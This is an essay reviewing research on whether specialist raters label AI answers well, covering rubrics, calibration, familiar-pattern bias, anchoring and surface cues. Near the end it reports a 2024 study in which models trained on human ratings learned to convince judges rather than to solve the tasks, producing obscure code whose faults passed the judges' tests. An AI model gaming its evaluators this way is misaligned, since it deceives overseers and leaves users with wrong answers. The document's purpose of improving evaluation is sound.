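The same flaw could affect the rubrics developers use to grade AI answers. If a rubric gives a point for each fact mentioned, a long answer that lists everything will outscore a short one that identifies what matters. A specialist who applies the rubric faithfully will then record a worse judgment than they would have made without it. But a generalist using the rubric would make the same mistake, so the problem is the rubric, not how the specialist responds to guidance.

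#### Whether checklists make expert examiners less reliable

The second complaint is closer to the expertise reversal effect. In a 1998 study, Regehr and colleagues had 53 surgery residents perform simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating.

Reliability here meant how consistent the residents' scores were across stations, not how well two surgeons agreed. It was 0.79 for the checklist and 0.85 for the overall rating alone. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an examination scored by checklist would need about twelve stations instead of eight to reach 0.85. Checklist scores alone explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%.

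That is good evidence that surgeons' overall judgments contain information that a checklist misses, but it doesn't show that using a checklist impairs those judgments. Overall ratings from surgeons who had just filled in a checklist had a reliability of 0.89, slightly higher than ratings from surgeons who had not. Regehr and colleagues concluded that the checklist made no real difference to the overall ratings. If detailed criteria had interfered with the surgeons' thinking, those ratings should have been worse.

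A more reliable scoring method is not necessarily better. Smee (2007), in *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, notes that general rating scales tend to be more reliable than checklists but may represent clinical expertise too narrowly.

*Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability* (Hurley, Giffin and colleagues, 2015) measured accuracy as well as agreement. Fifty-seven emergency physicians and senior residents watched four videos of a student examining patients. Each scored two videos with a 20-item checklist and two with a 40-item checklist that contained the same 20 items. A panel of four physicians had established the correct scores by watching the videos repeatedly.

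On the shared items, the observers were right 85.6% of the time with the short checklist and 84.5% with the long one. That difference could be due to chance, and it was well below the five points that Hurley and colleagues had decided in advance would matter. Agreement did not change significantly either. Average accuracy varied far more between observers, from 72.5% to 92.2%, so choosing accurate physicians would have mattered much more than shortening the list.

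Hurley and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Vu and others in which longer checklists did reduce accuracy. The observers in that study were the actors who played the patients. Extra detail therefore made people without medical training less accurate but barely affected physicians, the opposite of what expertise reversal would predict. The comparison is rough because the actors had to perform as well as observe.

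In one study, by contrast, examiners agreed less when they had detailed guidance. *Study on the Interrater Reliability of an OSPE (Objective Structured Practical Examination)* (Schmitt, Möltner and colleagues, 2016) examined how dentists in Frankfurt graded students' fillings and inlays. In 2010, three examiners used a short checklist and their own sense of quality. In 2012, four examiners used the same checklist with a detailed manual that defined each grade. The correlations between examiners' overall grades ranged from 0.58 to 0.68 in 2010 and from 0.33 to 0.52 in 2012. For the two dentists who graded in both years, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

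This result is consistent with detailed guidance disrupting expert judgment, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The students differed between the two years, and correlations fall when candidates are more alike in ability. The samples were also small. Schmitt and colleagues mention an average class size of about 22, and with that many students in each year, a change as large as the one for the two dentists would occur by chance about one time in five. The manual may also have been unclear, since it referred to enamel and dentine while the students worked on plastic teeth. The examiners had little time to consult it because they had to grade each step during a three-hour examination. Confusing instructions and too little time would probably trouble novices as well.

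### Physicians rating AI answers

The closest evidence on AI answers compares specialists' ratings of whole answers with their ratings of individual sentences. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to patients' questions. Other physicians had written a third of the answers, and two language models had written the rest. Each physician rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with a detailed codebook for each method.

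Rating by sentence raised physicians' agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 but lowered their agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a fact within one sentence but needs the whole answer to judge relevance. Rating by sentence also increased the time per answer from 239 to 460 seconds, though the physicians were no more confident in the results.

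The gain in agreement on correctness may be smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters acting by chance would choose each option equally often, regardless of how often they do choose it. Under the sentence method, the average correctness score was about 0.97 out of 1. On a pass-or-fail judgment, two raters who each passed a random 97% of answers would have a kappa of 0.88 without agreeing on which answers were wrong. The physicians may therefore have agreed more because they passed nearly every answer.

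There is some evidence that the raters' judgments improved as well. The answers by other physicians came from a dataset curated by a team of doctors, so they were probably correct. They scored only 0.78 for correctness when the raters judged them whole, but 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters had mistaken brevity for inaccuracy. If so, the more structured task corrected a bias in specialists' ratings. However, a method that passes almost everything will always look accurate on good answers.

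The study had no generalists, and every physician had a codebook, so it can't show whether long guidelines affect specialists differently. A direct test, which none of the studies above ran, would give short and long guidelines to both groups and compare their accuracy on the same AI answers. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) cites a related 2017 finding by Wu and Quinn that naming tools and giving concrete examples improved accuracy specifically when raters lacked relevant knowledge. That fits the milder pattern from the electrocardiogram studies, in which people who know the subject benefit less from guidance but are not harmed by it.

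A test of detailed guidance for experts would need reference answers as well as agreement figures. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made AI judges agree more with each other in the main comparison but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings. Human specialists might respond differently to clearer rubrics.

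## Experiments on whether experts' confidence exceeds their accuracy

Specialists who don't need a guideline may also feel they don't need to look things up. Whether that is safe depends on how well they judge their own accuracy. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by asking people factual questions and then asking how sure they are of their answers. None of the experiments below had people rate AI answers.

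### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish three errors that researchers had often grouped together as overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a physician who believes 95 of their 100 labels are right when 83 are. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is correct. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ranges that they are, say, 90% sure contain the true number, and then counting how many do.

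These errors don't always occur together. On difficult tasks, people overestimate their own score but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the opposite. A specialist working on hard comparisons could therefore underrate themselves relative to colleagues and still trust their own labels too much. *Are experts overconfident?* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2023) reviews the research on experts and reports mixed results, with overconfidence in some studies and underconfidence in others. It also reports that the few studies of overplacement suggest experts tend to rank themselves too low. Overestimation and overprecision matter more for labels than overplacement does, because they affect how hard a rater looks for a mistake.

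### How researchers score calibration

Suppose a physician compares 100 pairs of answers and gives a confidence for each choice.

| Stated confidence | Pairs | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | +10 points |
| 75% | 40 | 32 | 80% | −5 points |
| All pairs (average 87%) | 100 | 83 | 83% | +4 points |

The simplest score is average confidence minus accuracy, which is 4 points here. This score doesn't show that confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points on the pairs where the physician felt nearly certain, so researchers also compare the two at each level of confidence.

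These experiments also measure whether people are right more often when they are more confident. This physician is right only slightly more often. If the developer sent the physician's 40 less confident labels to a second reader, the reader could catch at most 8 of the 17 mistakes. Forty labels picked at random would contain about 7.

The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy. It is the average squared difference between a rater's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The physician scores about 0.15. A generalist who says 70% every time and gets 70 of 100 pairs right is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, so a well-calibrated rater can still be the worse one to hire.

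### Feeling like an expert

Some of the best-known evidence against experts comes from studies of how expert people think they are, not how expert they actually are. Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had made up, including "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that this held regardless of how much people actually knew, and that warning them about fictitious terms did not weaken the pattern. In another experiment, people who had just taken an easy geography quiz felt more knowledgeable and claimed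 to know more places that don't exist. Feeling knowledgeable therefore seems to cause at least some of the false claims.

Real knowledge has the opposite effect. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more claimed less knowledge of invented terms, though the researchers call this protection modest. Together, the two papers are a reason not to recruit raters by asking how expert they feel, but they don't justify avoiding people with real training.

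In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) found that more educated people judged fairly well how well they could explain familiar topics, but overrated their ability to explain topics related to their college major. When they had to give a full explanation, they were surprised by how limited it was. Fisher and Keil's explanation was that people did not realize how much detail they had forgotten. A college major is a weak form of expertise, and a cardiologist who uses the details of cardiology every week has less chance to forget them. The result applies better to a cardiologist rating an answer about skin disease, which they last studied in medical school.

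A little knowledge may make people more overconfident than either none or a lot. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), 86 undergraduates diagnosed imaginary patients from symptoms that appeared in three stages. One group had no help, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. By the last stage, confidence exceeded accuracy by 37 percentage points in the five-minute group, 23 in the group without help and 3 in the group that kept the sheet.

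In a second experiment, the students could ask for more symptoms before settling on a diagnosis. After the first stage, the five-minute group did so 42% of the time, and the other two groups 60%. But that group was no less accurate than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that stopping early made their diagnoses less accurate.

Neither experiment included experts, and the group that did best had a reference sheet rather than deeper knowledge. The results apply as much to generalists with a short training session as to specialists working outside their subfield. For both groups, the practical lesson is to keep reference material open while rating.

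### How often experts are right when they feel sure

Stronger tests compare people who differ in real knowledge. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals 20 questions about the university and 20 about the technology industry. Each group was expert on one set of questions and novice on the other, which removes the effect of differences such as age. Participants gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer.

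On questions with percentages as answers, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects roughly canceled out. On questions about quantities, the experts did slightly better than the novices, 43% to 36%. Experts were about as overconfident as novices, but their estimates were more useful.

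McKenzie and colleagues then asked 136 other students to guess the results for the percentage questions. These students expected the experts to be right 75% of the time and the novices 48%. A developer who assumes that a specialist who is certain is also accurate could make the same mistake.

McKenzie and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Graduate finance students were more overconfident about stock prices than undergraduates were. When professional auditors gave ranges meant to contain an account balance 98% of the time, the ranges did so 93% of the time. That is very good, but the experimenters had trained the auditors in how to state such ranges.

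An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern argues that asking people for ranges exaggerates their overconfidence. People try to be informative as well as correct, so they give a narrower range than their beliefs support. They look much less overconfident when researchers ask in other ways. If the essay is right, the low hit rates are weak evidence about how sure a rater is when choosing between two answers, since that choice involves no range.

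#### Experts who were better calibrated

Experts did much better in a study of early forecasts about the COVID-19 pandemic. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts, mainly statisticians, disease modelers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Everyone made four predictions for the end of the year, such as the number of UK deaths, and for each one gave a range that they were 75% sure would contain the outcome.

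A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain about three of the four outcomes. The median expert's ranges contained two and the median nonexpert's contained none, even among the quarter of nonexperts who scored highest on a numeracy test. The experts were still overconfident. Their median forecast was 30,000 deaths, and the outcome was 75,346. Only 36% of the experts' ranges contained that number, compared with 16% of the numerate nonexperts' ranges. The nonexperts were members of the public answering a survey, so they may have done worse than generalist raters would with clear instructions and time for research.

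Medical residents can even look underconfident. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, anesthesiology residents got 81% of items right but said they were confident in only 64% of their answers. Their confidence was informative, since they were right on 91% of the answers they were confident in and 63% of the rest. However, half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer. The apparent underconfidence also depends on what residents meant by "confident". A resident who uses the word only when at least 90% sure can seem underconfident on this measure even if they accurately judge how likely each answer is to be right.

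A study of soccer referees is harder to use. In *Faster, more accurate, more confident?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed videos of fouls to 30 experienced referees and 30 novices and asked whether each foul deserved a yellow card. The experienced referees were right 84% of the time and rated their confidence at 8.6 out of 10 on average. The novices were right 67% of the time and rated theirs at 7.2. Reading those ratings as 86% and 72% would make the novices overconfident by 5 points and the experienced referees by 2, but a rating out of ten is not a probability. The paper's discussion also says that novices were more overconfident, while its abstract and conclusion say that experts were. Its overconfidence index doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the reported values run from about 20 to 30, although the index as the paper describes it cannot exceed 10.

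#### Confidence in wrong answers

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, studied experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. On average, the experts were less overconfident than nonexperts, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts who were wrong. *The Overconfidence Game*, a summary by the study's funder, the John Templeton Foundation, explains that the experts' average was better because they had more right answers, about which they were justifiably confident.

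This is worrying if you rely on a specialist's doubts to find errors, but specialists also make fewer errors. Suppose a specialist gets 10 of 100 labels wrong and a generalist gets 30 wrong, and both feel sure of half their mistakes. The specialist then makes 5 confident errors and the generalist 15. Experts may also make their mistakes on different questions from generalists, and these will often be questions where the wrong answer feels familiar. For example, one of the statistics items was whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. It doesn't, but many trained people have learned that it does.

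Dinerstein (2024) reports in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’* that the experts' advantage in calibration disappeared when Han and Dunning adjusted for question difficulty, and the experts then looked more overconfident than the public. The unadjusted figures apply if a developer has specialists and generalists rate the same answers. But developers often give specialists only the difficult answers, which removes the easy items that made their average look good.

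It is also unclear whether learning more makes people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, people who scored higher on a knowledge test were better at this. But *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* cites research that followed medical students for ten semesters and found that their knowledge grew but this ability did not.

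### When experience produces sound judgment

These studies probably disagree in part because some experts had been able to learn more from their work than others. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters and nurses with excellent intuition, published a joint paper that set two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgment. The environment must be regular enough that visible signs predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse who suspects an infection in a newborn finds out within days whether the suspicion was right. A stock picker can practice for decades without learning much, because prices are so hard to predict. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

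James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers performed poorly. Physicians appeared on both lists. The successful groups tended to face similar problems repeatedly, receive feedback, and judge things rather than human behavior. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can also reduce all three kinds of overconfidence, but people seldom get such feedback.

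Rating AI answers only partly meets these conditions. A programmer who runs a model's code sees at once whether it works, but a physician who rates a reply to an anonymous question never learns what happened to the patient, and a lawyer who rates a contract clause never learns whether it held up in court. When raters do get feedback, it may be a comparison with another expert's labels, which teaches them to agree with that expert. The signs of a bad answer also change as models improve. A rater who learned to spot errors by their clumsy wording will miss them once the models write well.

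Success in the original job doesn't fill this gap. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that superior performance in one domain transfers little to others. A physician's intuition about a patient in the room draws on signs that a paragraph of text lacks. But generalists don't get better feedback on AI answers, and they start with less knowledge. So the two conditions are a reason to test specialists' quick impressions, not to expect generalists to do better. They also have little bearing on slower judgments, as when a pharmacist checks each dose against a current reference.

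#### Experienced programmers and AI tools

A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how people can have excellent feedback on one question but lack it on a closely related one. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

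These programmers found out quickly whether their code worked, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. They misjudged the effect of a new tool, not the quality of an answer. The trial also had no novices, so it can't show that experience made the misjudgment worse. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would save even more time, nearly 40%.

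The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the estimate unreliable and thought it probably understated the speedup, because many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

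### How overconfidence would affect the labels

Overconfident raters would probably report fewer ties. Nvidia's raters could say that one answer was "slightly better" or "much better", and a rater who trusts a faint impression too much will choose "much better". The reward model then learns a large difference in quality from weak evidence. This is a prediction, since the experiments above did not count ties.

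Overconfident experts may also skip checks. Hong and colleagues cite research in which highly confident physicians made more diagnostic errors than less confident colleagues and spent less time on rarer alternatives. They also describe a 1965 study in which clinicians received increasing amounts of information about one patient. The clinicians' confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy improved only modestly. A long, detailed AI answer could likewise make a rater feel better informed even though they haven't verified anything.

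Specialists may also give too little weight to advice. Researchers measure this by asking for an estimate, showing the person some advice, and asking again. If someone first says 40, sees advice of 60 and changes their estimate to 45, they have moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. In a 2019 paper, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave forecasting tasks to laypeople and to national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than the laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A specialist might dismiss a second rater's objection or an automated fact-check in the same way. But a rater who resists advice is also less likely to be swayed by a bad suggestion, so the harm depends on how good the advice is.

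Overconfidence could do the most damage if the developer weights labels by stated confidence. Suppose a specialist is 99% sure that answer A is better, while five generalists, each 70% sure, choose B. If all six are well calibrated and err independently, the correct weight for each vote is the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right. The specialist's vote gets 4.6 and the generalists' votes get 0.85 each, or 4.2 in total, so the developer trains the model to prefer A. But if the specialist is right only 80% of the time when claiming 99%, the correct weight for that vote is only 1.4, and B has about a 95% chance of being the better answer.

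## Experiments on how familiar cues and anchors mislead experts

Overconfidence does more harm because some of experts' mistakes are systematic rather than random. A familiar pattern can remind experts of a solution they already know and stop them from looking for a better one. An anchor, which is a number or verdict they see before making their own judgment, can pull that judgment toward it. Familiar patterns could make experts worse than novices, because a pattern misleads only people who have learned it. Anchors affect nearly everyone, so the question is whether expertise gives any protection against them.

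### Familiar solutions in chess

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. One long method solved all the early puzzles. Of the people who worked on these, 64% then failed a puzzle that only a shorter method could solve, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the early puzzles. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

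In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested whether familiar cues also mislead experts. They showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shorter one. One was smothered mate, a famous sequence that most young players learn, and it took five moves in this position. The other took three moves but was less familiar. Players who missed the shorter win then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. Another 24 players, all weaker, saw only this altered position.

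| Level | Players | Found the shorter win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

Masters distracted by the familiar solution did about as well as Class B players who weren't distracted, and players at the other levels showed a similar drop. Bilalić and colleagues therefore estimated that the familiar solution lowered performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game.

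The familiar solution removed much of the experts' advantage, but they did not fall below weaker players. When Bilalić and colleagues gave the original position to some players below Candidate Master level, all of them failed. The comparison that makes the experts look no better than average players had the two groups solving different problems. A second experiment gave 36 other experts four other positions, in which the best move was harder to see than a good familiar one. Among the International Masters and Grandmasters, 92% found the best move, compared with 69% of the Masters and 35% of the Candidate Masters. Weaker players who tried the same positions did far worse.

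Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared 17 experts with 17 unrated club players. In a position where the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 players in each group chose it. With only one position and two small groups, the true rates could easily differ by 30 percentage points in either direction. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert played it, although some club players did. If this carries over to labeling, specialists will usually reject a familiar answer that is bad, but they are more likely to go wrong when the familiar answer is acceptable and an unusual one is better.

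Rating also differs from these problems because both answers are already on the screen, so the rater has to recognize the better one rather than think of it. The third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues comes closer to rating. Twelve specialists in one line of play all solved a position where a standard plan works, and then one where a bishop on a different square ruins it. In the last position, the bishop was still on the bad square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Only four players, all Grandmasters, chose the plan. Most of the others considered it and rejected it.

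A cardiologist could make the same mistake by rejecting an answer that recommends a drug usually unsafe for the patient's condition, even though another detail in the question makes it the right choice. A generalist who doesn't know about the danger would not make that mistake, but would also miss the many cases where the drug is unsafe.

#### What the players noticed

The players who missed the shorter win looked for it for about as long as those who found it, typically under ten seconds. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report tracking the eyes of Candidate Masters working on the smothered mate position. The players said they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares involved in smothered mate. A specialist may therefore sincerely say they weighed both answers equally when they did not.

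Twelve other experts also underestimated the problem. After seeing both solutions, they guessed that 74% of Masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% did. The effect also lasted after the familiar solution was removed. Players who had already seen the position with smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the version without it, while comparable players who hadn't seen the earlier position took 37. In a labeling session, a familiar answer to one question might similarly affect how a specialist reads the next.

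### Changed rules and broken conventions

Expert habits should do the most damage when something they depend on has changed, like the recommended dose in the example of the two physicians. In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the deep structure of the game troubled experts more than novices, while superficial changes troubled novices more. The experts lost part of their advantage but still played the altered game better than the novices.

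*Expertise as mental set*, a 1998 paper by Wiley, describes an experiment in which people read about a new tax rule that disallowed some standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the rule correctly, even though they had just read it. This is the closest experimental match to a physician who keeps choosing a withdrawn dose. It also suggests that putting the new guideline in the labeling instructions may not be enough to make experts follow it.

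Wiley's experiments used word puzzles in which people look for a word that links several others. When the clues hinted at a wrong answer from baseball, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little. Another well-known finding that experience hurts performance did not replicate. In 1995, Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication in 1997 found that people with more experience handling liquids were better at it.

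Bilalić and colleagues object that studies like these test people outside their expertise. Knowing baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles, and bridge with new rules is a new game. This is a fair objection to the claim that experts are inflexible at their own work. It is less reassuring about labels, because these studies found problems on tasks that are close to the expert's own work and call on the same knowledge. Rating a chatbot's answer is that kind of task for a physician.

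#### Programmers and unconventional code

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich gave programmers short programs with one line removed and asked them to fill it in, without telling them what the programs were for. Some of the programs followed the usual conventions, and others broke one but still ran. For example, a variable called "LeastLetter" might hold the letter nearest the end of the alphabet.

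The more experienced group filled in 61% of the lines correctly overall, and the novices 48%. All of that difference came from the conventional programs. On the others, the experienced group again lost their advantage but did no worse than the novices. Détienne adds in *Expert Programming Knowledge* that experts tended to write the conventional line even where it was wrong, as they would if they were relying on what such programs normally do.

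The samples provide limited evidence about professionals. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) lists 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 people from industry. The advanced students were the "experts" in the fill-in task. The professionals took part only in a memory task, in which they recalled the key lines of conventional programs sooner than those of unconventional ones.

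Code from a language model usually has sensible names and a standard layout, so a programmer who reads it quickly may assume it does what it appears to do and miss errors. Running the code would expose many of these errors.

### House prices and prison sentences

Anchors work differently because the misleading information comes from outside. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 65 gave higher estimates than people who saw 10.

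In 1987, Northcraft and Neale took real estate agents and students to see a house and asked them to estimate its value. Everyone got the same information except for the listing price, which the researchers varied. Both agents and students gave higher estimates when the listing price was higher. Researchers often measure this effect with an anchoring index, which is the difference between the average estimates of people shown the high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0% means that the anchor had no effect, and 100% means that estimates shifted by as much as the anchor did. Kahneman later reported an index of 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. He noted that the agents, unlike the students, denied that the listing price had influenced them.

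Later studies of property professionals found effects of different sizes. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for agents. But Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, found little effect when appraisers valued a vacant piece of industrial land. Those who had seen an anonymous expert's earlier estimate moved toward it by an amount that could have been due to chance. Listing prices and colleagues' estimates both carry some information, so it is reasonable to give them some weight, but the agents wrongly believed that the listing price had not influenced them.

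A number can sway legal experts even when they have been told it is random. For *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave 39 judges and prosecutors, with an average of thirteen years' experience, the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The file included a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, which the instructions said was random. Participants who saw the lower demand gave an average sentence of about four months, and those who saw the higher one gave about six.

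In another experiment, 52 junior lawyers rolled loaded dice to set the sentencing demand themselves. Their average sentences were 5.3 months after a low roll and 7.8 months after a high roll, an anchoring index of about 42%. Most of them (79%) said the number was irrelevant to their decision. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes the participants as lawyers with their first experience of criminal cases, though popular accounts often say they were experienced judges.

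Neither experiment included people without legal training, so they show that expertise doesn't remove the effect, but they don't show that expertise makes it worse. In the wider set of studies that Englich reviews, experienced judges moved toward the anchor as much as junior lawyers did. The only difference was that the judges were more certain of their sentences.

Warning people about anchors may not do much to reduce their effect. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate earlier findings about what strengthens or weakens anchoring. In one, from 2024, anchoring was robust, but warnings, mental load and enjoyment of hard thinking did not change it as the original researchers had claimed. These were not studies of experts.

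### Context in fingerprint comparison

Non-numerical information can also act as an anchor. In 2006, Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly declared a match after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Each pair actually came from the examiner's own past work, and the examiner had judged it a match about five years earlier. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

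With only five examiners and one striking story, this study is thin evidence that context overwhelms expertise, though people often cite it as proof. Dror and Charlton followed it the same year with six examiners, who each judged eight pairs from their own old cases. Some pairs came with a misleading detail, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed 6 of 48 decisions, including 2 on pairs with no added context. Some of the changes in the first study could also have been ordinary inconsistency.

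Later experiments found weaker effects. In 2008, Hall and Player gave 70 examiners the same print with a story about either a murder or a forgery, and the story made no clear difference to their conclusions. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave examiners and novices suggestions about what another examiner had concluded. The suggestions made the examiners more cautious, so they reached fewer definite conclusions, but they did not make more errors. The novices did make more errors, especially when the suggestion was wrong.

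In that study, expertise did protect people. Examiners have a trained procedure and features they can check against each other, while the length of a criminal sentence or the value of a house leaves much more room for judgment. Labels vary in the same way. Checking whether an answer gives the right dose is more like comparing fingerprints, while deciding whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for helpfulness is more like choosing a criminal sentence. I expect an anchor to move helpfulness ratings much more.

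### Surface cues in AI answers

When a person writes an answer, its appearance is some evidence of its quality. Someone who uses clinical terms correctly and cites the right trials has usually studied medicine. A language model can produce the same terms, citations and confident tone whether or not the content is right, so cues that specialists have used successfully for years may stop working.

Specialists could be more vulnerable to some of these cues than generalists. A note laid out the way a good colleague would write it means more to a physician than to someone who has never seen such a note. But the physician can also check the content, and the chess experts' success at avoiding blunders suggests that checking often keeps experts from being misled. Testing whether specialists are more vulnerable requires experiments that vary the cues, keep the content fixed and record each rater's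 expertise.

Most experiments so far have varied the cues but have not compared different kinds of raters. In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in a more or less assertive tone, and found that crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers. In 2025, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even if the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The same year, an analysis of about 12,000 votes from Search Arena, a site where the public compares AI search tools, found that voters favored answers with more citations, including citations that did not support the claims next to them.

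The evidence on specialists is more indirect. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* seem to have mistaken brevity for inaccuracy when they rated whole answers, so medical training does not fully protect raters from being swayed by length. It's unclear whether generalists would have made this mistake more or less often.

Cues become more dangerous once a developer trains a model on the ratings, because training rewards whatever raters respond to. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The models got better at convincing people but not at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers to reading questions 24 percentage points more often than before the training, and wrong programs 18 points more often.

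The judges knew how to program, and the trained model had adapted to how they checked its programs. Its code was harder to read, and its faulty programs more often passed the simple tests the judges wrote. If all the raters check for the same errors, training can remove those errors and leave the ones nobody checks for, which is a different problem from a specialist being fooled by a nice layout. The programmers would probably have caught more errors with more time, and the study had no judges without programming skills for comparison.

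### Raters who see a machine's verdict first

Developers also create anchors when they ask people to review automated grades. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common arrangement in which an AI judge scores an answer and a person corrects the score if they disagree. The developer then often gives the corrections to the judge as examples. According to the essay, people who are overloaded or short of time tend to approve whatever score the judge proposed.

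Agudo and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people see advice before or after forming their own judgment. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. The experiments did not compare experts with novices, so we cannot tell from them whether expertise protects people from wrong advice.

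In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a category that they were told came from an AI system. When the suggested category was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the 11 least experienced were right 20% of the time, the 11 with moderate experience 25%, and the 5 most experienced 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse after a wrong suggestion. Because that group had only five people, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

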